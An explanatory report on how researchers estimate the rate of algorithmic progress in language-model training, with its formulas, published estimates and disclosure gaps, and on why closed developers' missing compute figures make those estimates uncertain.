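# Estimating algorithmic progress when frontier AI developers do not publish their data

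## What an estimate of algorithmic progress needs, and what closed developers withhold

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of capability. It is one of two main reasons AI systems have improved so quickly; the other is that developers keep buying more chips. Forecasters care about the rate of algorithmic progress because it largely determines how long it takes for a capability that only a handful of companies can afford this year to become cheap enough for many others. To measure that rate, researchers need to know how much computation went into training each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the most capable models, do not publish this information, so most published rates are based on other developers' models and outside guesses about the computation used for the leading ones.

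### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication), and the largest training runs take well over 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year.

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some test score in January and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach it a year later, a fivefold gain in efficiency. If the developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP again with the newer method, it gets a better model, which would have required 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. That figure is the run's effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If the developer also triples its training compute, effective compute rises to 1.5 ×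 10²⁶ FLOP, fifteen times the starting point.

The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because the usual definition counts savings from better training data as well as from new algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, prefers "software progress" in its Gradient Updates newsletter, since cleaner and better-chosen data may account for more of the saving than new algorithms do.

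According to the same newsletter, every estimate from observed models requires a release date, a measure of capability and a figure for training compute. Release dates are easy to find, but capability is harder to measure because models tend to master a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) within a year or two, after which it no longer separates good models from better ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting 179 models and 38 overlapping benchmarks to a single scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. Epoch AI keeps a rescaled version up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

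Ho and colleagues then tie capability to compute with one line:

C = k ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F its training compute and ln the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability a developer gains each time it multiplies compute by about 2.7. The efficiency level b represents everything in the method and data that raises capability at a given amount of compute.

If two models released a year apart are equally capable, then k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂. Rearranging gives F₁/F₂ = exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b over the year. This ratio is the year's efficiency gain. In Ho and colleagues' central case, k is 0.168 and Δb is 0.297, so the gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

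The slope is the less reliable of the two inputs. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models because Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each generation, so differences in score should come from compute alone. Outsiders cannot do the same for Claude or Gemini without compute figures. The formula also assumes that a new method raises b without changing k. A method that saves more compute at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹ (a scale-dependent gain) would violate that assumption, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test for it.

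Without F, the formula gives only the growth in effective compute, which is compute growth multiplied by efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues find that the best models of the day gain about 0.55 units a year. With k still at 0.168, that rise implies that effective compute grew by a factor of exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26. If the developer used 26 times as much compute, its methods did not improve at all. If it used the same amount as before, they became 26 times as efficient. If it used five times as much, they became about five times as efficient. All three cases produce the same benchmark results, so testing the finished model cannot distinguish a better method from a larger training run.

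### Counting the operations in a training run

When a developer does not state its training compute, outsiders can often work it out from the model's size and the amount of data. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, sets out the reasoning. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many again. Hence the rule of thumb:

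training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approximation. It gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, known as the active parameters. The rule should count only these. A model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. Using the total would give a figure fifteen times too high. So outsiders who know a model's total size still can't reliably estimate its training compute unless the developer also describes the architecture.

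The rule also covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest run, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the successes. Reinforcement learning uses operations to produce the attempts as well as to learn from them, so the size of the dataset no longer determines the total compute. Epoch AI's newsletter says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. This gap matters more than it once did, since much of the recent improvement in leading models comes from training them to reason at length. If F omits that compute, the formula above will attribute the resulting gains to a rise in b and overstate algorithmic progress.

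### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two different quantities. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain in the leading developers' own methods at the largest scale they train. Catch-up progress is the fall in the least compute anyone uses to match an existing capability.

Catch-up progress is much easier to measure than frontier progress. Researchers can choose a capability level, list the models that reach it, and track how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to train one falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, takes this approach. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how good last year's method would have been with this year's compute. A developer can approximate this by training a series of small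 models with the old method and extrapolating upwards. Outsiders mostly can't, because they don't have the method.

The two rates can differ. Suppose a leading developer reaches some score with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and eleven months later a smaller company reaches it with a tenth of that. The smaller company may have trained its model on the leader's outputs (distillation), and it knew from the start that the score was attainable. The leader had neither advantage, and they don't show how much more capability the leader will get from its next 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

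Still, people routinely quote catch-up rates as if they described the frontier. Epoch AI's newsletter includes catch-up measurements (it calls them the "lines on a graph" approach) among its estimates of software progress in general. It then uses the general rate to discuss how fast AI systems might improve themselves once they automate AI research, which is a question about what happens inside a leading laboratory. The rate depends heavily on which quantity somebody measured. The usual figure for pre-training up to 2023 is 3 times a year, while MIRI's range for catch-up since then is 16 to 60 times a year.

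### What developers disclose

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and read its size and architecture from the file. The developer often states the number of training tokens too, and the rule of six then gives an estimate of the training compute. Developers tend to disclose little else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none comes with the full data recipe. Developers of closed models, which they offer only as a service, usually keep the size and architecture secret as well.

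The most systematic record of what developers withhold is an index that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The table shows the percentage of indicators that nine of these companies satisfied in the areas relevant to training compute. "Data" means the size and make-up of the training data, and "model" means basics such as the model's size, its architecture and the earlier models it derives from.

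| Developer and model | Weights | Data | Compute | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | open | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | open | 20 | 44 | 75 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | open | 20 | 22 | 75 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | open | 20 | 11 | 75 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | closed | 40 | 100 | 75 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | closed | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | closed | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | closed | 0 | 11 | 0 |
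| OpenAI, o3 | closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google and xAI score 11 per cent because each discloses only whose data centres it used, which is one of nine indicators. Of the thirteen companies, only IBM and Writer state the compute of the final training run, and both work on a small scale. IBM puts the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues note that, going by Epoch AI's estimates, the developers whose models probably used the most compute disclose the least.

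The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop is probably because the test got harder, since the researchers rewrote most of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies also stopped disclosing basic facts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

The leading developers had begun withholding information well before that. In 2020, OpenAI still published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, Epoch AI had to base its compute estimate on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. It gives the estimate its lowest confidence grade, which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. At sixfold progress a year, an error that large equals nearly two years of progress. In October 2023, Stanford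 HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) described the field as becoming less transparent, with OpenAI as its example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration among the details that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing for several of their largest models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code. The report still charts a steady rise in training compute, but its figures for the leading American models are outside estimates.

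Model documents from 2026 disclose little of the information an estimate needs. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, but gives no amounts. The card does make clear that the two products share one set of weights, so outsiders can avoid counting the same training run twice.

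The EU's AI Act has led to slightly more disclosure by obliging developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September, covers types and quantities of data. It also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so an estimate of its training compute need not include an older model's training. But the rule of six requires the number of active parameters as well as the amount of data, so even an exact token count would not be enough to calculate the compute.

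OpenAI also said that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, at its Stargate site in Texas, as Constellation Research reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Calculating the FLOP used also requires the type of chip, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, typically 30 to 50 per cent. If the run could have lasted anywhere from one month to four, the uncertainty in its length and in that share alone makes the highest estimate nearly seven times the lowest. The number of chips also does not show how OpenAI divided their time between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

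Many researchers handle these gaps by leaving out models whose compute is unknown. This would do little harm if the omitted models resembled the rest, but they come from the developers with the most chips and the most unpublished research, so they may be improving at a different rate. Estimates can also be wrong for models whose compute is known. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some of the quality of a developer's algorithms is missing from the data, and that developers may take this quality into account when choosing how much compute to spend. A statistical model that uses only compute and dates can then attribute gains from better algorithms to compute, or the reverse.

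## How rates are estimated from open-weight and academic models

Compute figures are missing for most closed models, so researchers use academic models, open-weight releases and the few closed models whose compute outsiders have estimated. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from under 3 times a year to about 60 times a year. Some of that spread is real, because the studies cover different years and do not all measure the same thing. But much of it results from which models had usable compute figures and what the researchers assumed about the others.

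### Academic models, 2012 to 2023

The familiar figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper measures capability by perplexity because people had reported it in much the same form for a decade. Perplexity reflects how much probability a language model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. The test texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and an older collection, the Penn Treebank.

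The researchers gathered over 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. Only 231 had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the method requires. The study's compute data therefore depend on what the papers happened to report.

The calculation starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss L (the logarithm of its perplexity) from its parameters N and its training tokens D:

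L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

More parameters shrink the first term, and more data shrinks the second. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They then "augmented" the law so that a parameter or a token is worth more in later years, replacing N with N × exp(nt) and D with D × exp(dt), where t is years since a reference date. If n were 0.1, a 2020 model would perform like a 2019 model with about 10 per cent more parameters.

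Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The published fit implies that n is about 0.06 and d about 0.90, so a year of progress multiplies effective compute by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. The headline median estimate is slightly higher, at 2.7 times a year, which means the required compute halves every 8.4 months. The separate values of n and d are unreliable because, when the researchers refitted the equation to resampled data, n tended to rise whenever d fell, and only the sum stayed reasonably steady.

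The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives the same interval, rounded to "roughly 2-6x per year", based on a 2024 study. The interval is probably too narrow. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten that predicted best gives an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The fast end of that interval is over 250 times a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the central figure unchanged.

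The choice of tests largely determined which models could be in the sample. Academic papers report perplexity on WikiText and the Penn Treebank, but companies selling chatbots have little reason to. Outsiders can't easily measure it themselves, because the calculation requires the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, but a chatbot service generally returns only text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher are in the sample because their developers still published their size and data. OpenAI did not publish these for GPT-4, so it could not have been included whatever its perplexity.

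The resulting sample consists mostly of small, old models. About 80 per cent of those with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and the top of that range is a thousandth of 10²⁵. More than half use earlier designs, such as recurrent networks, instead of the transformer architecture behind today's leading models. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of 22,000 times, but the researchers acknowledge that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. If some methods save more compute in larger runs, a sample like this will provide little evidence of how much they save at the frontier.

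The study also deliberately excludes post-training, though the effects of post-training would hardly have shown up in perplexity. Training a model to follow instructions, or to work through a mathematics problem before answering, does not make it better at predicting Wikipedia articles.

Another weakness is that the equation treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient. Anson Ho, a first author of the study, now calls that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's newsletter, and reports Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The study also cannot show whether progress was speeding up. The researchers compared rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017. For the other years, the later rate was slightly higher, but they had too little data to draw firm conclusions.

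The researchers also tried a simpler check, measuring how little compute later models needed to match the perplexity of three well-known models. The compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year for Megatron-LM, 4.1 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gopher. The researchers did not rely on these estimates because they depended heavily on the reference model and few later models had known compute.

### Lines through the least-compute models, 2023 to 2025

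Aaron Scher's December 2025 post for MIRI uses that simpler check as its main method. Scher measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmark scores compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database, after correcting a few entries he thought were wrong.

For every fifth score on the index, from 5 to 65, Scher kept only the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time and took its slope as the rate for that score.

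The slopes vary widely. At a score of 20, with eight record-setting models, required compute fell by a factor of 8.6 a year. It fell by a factor of 210 a year at 25, about 17 at 30 and about 30,000 at 45. At 50, where only two models define the line, it fell by a factor of 2.1 a year. The median across scores is a factor of 16 a year. Scher also took a weighted average, choosing the weights by judgement and setting them to zero for the four highest scores. The result was 57, which he rounds to 60.

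The median is safer to quote than the weighted average, because a single score accounts for much of the difference between them. Dropping the line for a score of 45 and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. That line begins in February 2025 with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher points out that nobody found an order of magnitude of algorithmic improvements in that week.

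Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result depended largely on two models. Many people regard Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, and Grok 3 as models whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any later model of similar ability will look very efficient by comparison. Shah expected that without these two models the method would give much the same rates as earlier work. He suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama, and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

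Scher replied that Llama 3.1 405B sets a record at only one score, 25, and isn't the most influential model there. At scores of 30, 35 and 40, neither model is involved, and compute still falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. When he reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he noted that removing two data points had moved the average quite a lot.

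The objection is therefore wrong about those two models, but the worry behind it remains, because Scher can start a line only at a model with a compute figure. Scher conceded this in his reply. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute. If so, including it would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply. In this case, leaving out a closed model makes catch-up look faster than it was. Shah would usually expect such omissions to make catch-up look slower, and it is unclear from the data which of them is right.

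Similar gaps appear at both ends of the scale. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for the four lowest scores. GPT-3.5 had passed the lowest of these months earlier, but it was left out because nobody had a compute estimate for it. At the top, the first model to reach 65 is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, at the end of September 2025. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became the first to reach that score, in July. The change also raised the rate at a score of 50 from 2 times a year to more than 10¹⁶ times a year. That figure is implausible, and it shows how limited the method is near the frontier, where one doubtful compute estimate can determine the whole slope.

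Shah also argued that even a rate of 16 to 26 overstates catch-up. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Later models also tend to reason at length before answering, so they need more compute each time someone uses them, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

Scher compared two Alibaba models as a sanity check. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher on the benchmark index. That is an elevenfold saving in training compute, equivalent to more than 40-fold a year. But the newer model produced about 60 million tokens in completing the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, and probably cost more to run despite being smaller. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole saving,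 though, because the two models were also close in ability before post-training, on a different set of benchmarks.

Scher and Shah ended up with similar predictions about catch-up. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its compute, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Both thought 3 times a year was too low a rate for catch-up. Scher's overall guess was 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. He did not offer these estimates as a measure of frontier progress.

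### A slope from three LLaMA families

Ho and colleagues tried the same approach on their own capability scale. The yearly savings they found ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median around 10. They put these results in an appendix because they considered them unreliable. Their main estimate, about 6 times a year, uses the line C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the efficiency level.

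Ho and colleagues' slope of 0.168 is an average over LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models from each family. Meta published the sizes and token counts, so outsiders can calculate the compute of these twelve models with some confidence. Ho and colleagues assumed that the same slope holds for every other model, including closed ones. For each model with a compute estimate, they subtracted 0.168 × ln F from its capability score and treated the remainder as b. They then measured how fast b rose among models that were the most capable of their time.

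The slope affects the answer twice. Suppose that the best models gain g units of capability a year while the logarithm of their compute rises by f. Then b rises by g − kf, and dividing by k gives the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain:

ln(gain) = g/k − f

With a smaller slope k, b accounts for more of the improvement, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues show this effect by repeating the calculation with each model family's slope.

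| Family that supplies the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

Every row uses the same frontier models, but the estimated rate varies from 4 to 20 depending on which open-weight family is used to estimate the slope. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to discard it. They could not explain why Meta's third generation gained so much less from extra compute than its first two.

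This problem matters particularly for closed models because better disclosure of compute would not solve it. A closed developer might publish exact figures for two models released a year apart, the newer of which scored 0.5 units higher after five times as much training compute. The LLaMA 2 slope would imply that the developer's methods became 2.4 times as efficient over the year, while the LLaMA 3.1 slope would imply 13 times. To choose between these estimates, outsiders would need the developer's own slope, which requires results from several models of different sizes that it trained in the same way. Without those results, the measured efficiency of a closed model partly depends on how well Meta's models improved with scale.

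One way Ho and colleagues tried to get around the shortage of families was to include distilled models, which let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The average slope hardly changed, and the estimated rate was a factor of about 5 per year. They also had doubts about excluding these models, because developers often don't reveal whether a model is distilled. For example, OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, which the study treats as a frontier model, from GPT-4.5.

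Another way was to fit one line through every model with a compute estimate. This includes closed models in the slope estimate, but later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gain from better methods is counted as gain from compute. The slope rises to 0.22 and the rate drops to 2.7 times a year, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 6.5. Adding the release date to the regression is supposed to separate the two effects. When Ho and colleagues did this, they got 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. The two intervals do not overlap, although both regressions come from the same paper and use much the same data.

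The estimate also depends, though less, on which models are followed. The central estimate, a factor of 6 per year, is based on the most capable models over time. Following the models with the highest b, those most efficient for their compute, gives a factor of about 9 per year, with a range of 3 to 40. The two sets of models can differ because a developer trying to build the best possible model may accept some inefficiency.

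Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also take the slope relating capability to compute from open-weight models, but they measure capability by time horizon. A model's time horizon, as defined by the evaluation group METR, is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the paper estimates that a 1 per cent increase in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 per cent.

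Models' time horizons doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Given the estimated slope between horizon and compute, this implies that effective compute grew about 14 times a year. Actual training compute grew perhaps fourfold a year, and dividing by that leaves about 3.5 times a year for better methods and data. Whitfill and colleagues took the growth in training compute from Epoch AI's estimates for the non-Chinese models that METR had tested, so this calculation includes closed models. The estimate's 95 per cent interval runs from 1.9 to 37, and the researchers warn against relying on a slope from just two model families.

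Whitfill and colleagues point out that an open-weight family can be misleading. Meta trained the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so only the number of parameters grew. Frontier developers have probably kept the ratio of data to parameters closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues used a scaling law to correct for this difference, and the points then fell closer to a straight line, whereas Ho and colleagues used raw compute.

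### Published rates side by side

Several of the central estimates cluster around 3 times a year, but they describe different things, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three of them. The 8-month halving time is for pre-training up to 2023. The figure of about 4 times a year is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from the prices of open-weight models and describes the cost of running a finished model.

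The newest attempt to combine the evidence, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), also mixes its sources, pooling four estimates into a rate of about 2.5x a year. The main one is the estimate from open-weight prices, which suits a paper about the efficiency of running AI researchers rather than training them. The other three are the 2024 study of language models, a set of experiments with older architectures, and a study of image recognition. None of the four uses training compute from a current closed model. Tadepalli finds that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude and calls for better data on efficiency in frontier models.

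Ho's guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is much higher, at a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It is meant to cover all training, including post-training, which most other estimates capture only in part. He presents the figure as a judgement that might easily change. He is more confident that the rate is at least "several times per year", because different approaches all allow for progress that fast.

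The approaches share inputs, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. MIRI, Ho and colleagues, and Whitfill and colleagues all take compute estimates from Epoch AI, and the last two both rely on Llama 3.1 for part of their slope. An error in either input would affect every estimate that uses it. The 2024 study largely avoids this problem but is the furthest from today's frontier.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Interval | Source of the compute figures |
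|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); later 1.5–64× | Parameters and tokens stated in published papers |
| MIRI, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 57× (weighted average) | 2–200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) | Epoch AI's database; many closed models missing |
| Ho and colleagues, slope from LLaMA | 6× | 1–50× across families | Meta's published figures for the slope; Epoch AI's estimates for frontier models |
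| Ho and colleagues, one slope for all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) | Epoch AI's estimates |
| Ho and colleagues, regression with date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | Epoch AI's estimates |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 for the slope; Epoch AI's estimates for non-Chinese models |
| Tadepalli, pooled, mainly running costs | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | No new compute figures; open-weight prices and three earlier studies |
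| Ho's guess for Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Judgement based on earlier estimates |

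## Why unseen models could be improving faster or slower

None of these rates comes from a closed developer's own training records. A forecaster who applies one to frontier models has to assume that the leading developers' methods improve about as fast as everyone else's, and that gaps in the data haven't distorted the estimate.

A closed developer can be well ahead without improving faster. Suppose OpenAI always needs half as much compute as Alibaba to reach a given capability. Both companies' compute requirements then fall at the same yearly rate, and an estimate of that rate from Alibaba's models would also be right for OpenAI's. The rates differ only while the lead is growing or shrinking. If the lead grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4 over two years, the factor by which OpenAI's requirement fell each year would be about 1.4 times Alibaba's.

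### Differences between developers

Most of the regressions behind the published rates treat all developers as equally efficient at any given date. To see what happens when they aren't, take the line C = k ln F + b and split the efficiency level b into a part that rises with time and a part that depends on the developer:

C = k ln F + gt + u

Here t is the date in years, g is the yearly rise in efficiency, and u is how far a developer is above or below the average for its date. The logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain is g/k. Researchers have figures for C, F and t but not for u, so they leave u out.

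Now suppose that developers with more compute also have better methods. Among models of the same date, each extra unit of ln F comes with λ extra units of u. If ln F grows by f a year across the sample, then u = λ(ln F − ft), plus noise. Substituting this gives

C = (k + λ) ln F + (g − λf)t + noise

The regression therefore overestimates k and underestimates g, which makes g/k too low. For example, suppose k is 0.168 and g is 0.30, so the true gain is 6 times a year, and compute grows fivefold a year. If λ is 0.032, the regression gives a gain of only 3.5 times a year. If developers with weak methods make up for them with extra compute, so that λ is −0.032, the regression gives a gain of 13 times a year.

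Changes in which developers are in the sample cause a different error. If efficient developers join over time, the average of u rises by s each year. The regression can't separate this rise from progress, so it gives (g + s)/k, and the estimated yearly gain is too high by a factor of exp(s/k). With s at 0.05, a true sixfold gain is estimated as eightfold. When efficient developers leave the sample, the estimate is too low. If OpenAI's methods were better than average when it stopped publishing model sizes, its departure made later progress look slower than it was. DeepSeek's arrival would have had the opposite effect.

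Whitfill worked through the problem of unequal developers for the best-known estimate, the gain of 2.7 times a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. He adds an error term for differences between developers and, to keep the algebra short, considers only the training data:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − γt − βε

L is the loss and D the number of training tokens, as before. The exponent β measures how strongly loss falls as data increases, γ is the yearly improvement, and ε is how much more than average a developer gets out of each token. The rate of progress is γ/β. Whitfill proves that the estimated rate is too low if developers with more data also use it better. It is too high if they use it worse, provided that the link between having more data and using it worse isn't too strong.

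He finds it hard to say which is true. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineering, but a firm with better algorithms may need less data. If Anthropic only wants the leading product and can beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset, it has no reason to train on a massive one.

Grok 3, by reputation, combined weak methods with heavy compute, and DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, is an example of the reverse. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Gopher matches two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of their compute. If an estimate doesn't account for differences between developers, this looks as if algorithms got worse between 2021 and 2023. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, suspects the reason is DeepMind's private data, which included about 20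 times as much text from books.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. A true gain of 45 per cent a year came out as 16.5 per cent when dataset size and efficiency had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ in efficiency, which he had to assume.

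He suggests that true progress could be nine times slower if developers with more data use it worse. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's regression. If the regression's β is nine times too small, γ/β is nine times too large. The compute needed for a given loss would then halve roughly every six years instead of every eight months, a gain of about 12 per cent a year.

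Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it is better read as an extreme case than as a best guess. The 2024 study instead attributes the low β to the scale of the models in its dataset. The selection effect would also have to be enormous to explain the whole discrepancy. By Whitfill's formula, a developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would have to get only about an eighth as much out of each token.

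A comparison within one company also makes such slow progress hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as its GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a test of exam questions. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress of 2 to 5 times a year from OpenAI's models on this test. Differences between developers can't explain this gain, although targeted data and post-training improve MMLU scores in a way that they don't improve perplexity.

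Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments, in which researchers choose the compute and the algorithm themselves.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to look for the source of the 22,000-fold saving in compute that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with older and newer methods on the same web text and compared how much compute each method needed to reach the same loss. The runs used 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and every model had under 30 million parameters.

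Experiments at this scale accounted for very little of the 22,000-fold gain. The biggest change tested was from the LSTM (long short-term memory network, the leading recurrent design before 2017) to the transformer. Together with several refinements to the transformer, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Estimates from other papers covered the untested improvements: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

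The refinements also saved less together than their individual savings would suggest. Multiplying the individual savings between an early transformer and a modern one gives a factor of 3.5, but making all the changes at once gave a factor of only 1.3, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis of the study's first version. The analysis is by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

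Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the missing factor. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below. In their runs, the transformer's loss above that floor fell in proportion to F^−0.093, where F is training compute, and the LSTM's fell in proportion to F^−0.067. To match a transformer trained with F, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to F^(0.093/0.067), or about F^1.39. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of these two amounts, grows as about F^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.4 times larger.

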